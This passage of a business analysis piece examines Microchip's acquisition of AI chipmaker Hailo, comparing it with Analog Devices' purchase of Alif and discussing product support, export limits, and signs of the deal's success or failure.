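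Microchip's competitor Analog Devices bought Alif Semiconductor, which makes low-power microcontrollers with built-in NPUs, in the same months. Analog Devices agreed in September to pay $1.35 billion in cash and had completed the purchase by mid-November, according to Evertiq's *Analog Devices completes acquisition of Alif Semiconductor* (2026). If Hailo cost less than $100 million, Analog Devices paid more than 13 times as much for Alif.

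Hailo gave Microchip more AI computing power than Alif would have, for much less money, but in a form that fewer of Microchip's customers can use. Alif's products would arguably have suited Microchip better, because a small customer that already uses microcontrollers could switch to one with an NPU without adding a camera processor or a second chip.

### Since the closing

In mid-November, Hailo's website listed only its existing chips, which is unsurprising two months after the sale. It also listed cars among the applications, though Hailo had spent the year moving toward robots and drones.

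Raspberry Pi users had worried about support. When Hailo announced the Microchip deal on its community forum, one user asked what would happen to the Hailo-10H on the Raspberry Pi AI HAT+ 2, an add-on board. Hailo replied that it would continue to support and maintain all its products, but it gave no dates and made no promise about how many chips Raspberry Pi would get. Hobbyist boards bring in little money, so Microchip could easily cut their supply during a shortage, but that would damage the developer community it cited as a reason for the purchase.

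Neither the number of employees who moved to Microchip nor a road map for the next generation of chips is public. Both matter more than the product list, because a chipmaker can keep selling old chips long after the engineers who designed them have left.

It is also unclear how many of Hailo's Chinese customers have stayed. Hailo's website still has a Chinese version, and Microchip sells to Chinese camera suppliers, so Microchip has no obvious wish to leave China. US limits on AI chips probably don't prevent these sales. The main US threshold, set in 2023, is a score of 4,800, which is roughly a chip's TOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Hailo-8 scores 26 × 8 = 208. Restrictions on particular buyers are a bigger risk. The US put the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua on a trade blacklist in 2019, and a US owner has more reason to be careful with such customers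 than an independent Israeli company had.

Microchip announced its next purchase, VORAGO, on October 9, less than three weeks after the Hailo deal closed, dpa-AFX reported. VORAGO's radiation-hardened microcontrollers fit Microchip's main business much more obviously than Hailo's chips do, since Microchip already sells microcontrollers and space-grade chips.

### Signs of success or failure

The earliest sign of success would be a Microchip circuit board that combines a Hailo chip with a PolarFire FPGA or a Microchip processor, with software for both. It would show that Sanghi's "platforms" exist as actual products. Microchip could release such a board in 2027 without designing new chips.

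A new chip would be stronger evidence, since Microchip would have to commit tens of millions of dollars to it. The Hailo-15 took about three years to go from announcement to the finished cameras at CES. On the same schedule, a chip announced in 2027 would appear in customers' products around 2030. An SoC with Hailo's NPU would also prove Peddie's expectation wrong.

Hailo's sales will be harder to track because Microchip will probably report them within a larger product line. If they reached 1% of Microchip's total, or about $59 million a year, Sanghi would have a reason to mention them to investors. At $40 a chip, Hailo would need to sell about 1.5 million chips a year, 15 times its past average.

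Staff departures would probably be the first sign of failure. If Danon and other senior engineers left within a year or two, or Microchip closed the Israeli center it was expected to open, the company would have little chance of producing a competitive successor. It would be just as serious if Microchip announced it was ending sales of the Hailo-15, because that chip doesn't depend on another company's processor. A write-down in Microchip's accounts would be less informative, because Microchip has little to write down if the price was as low as Globes reported.
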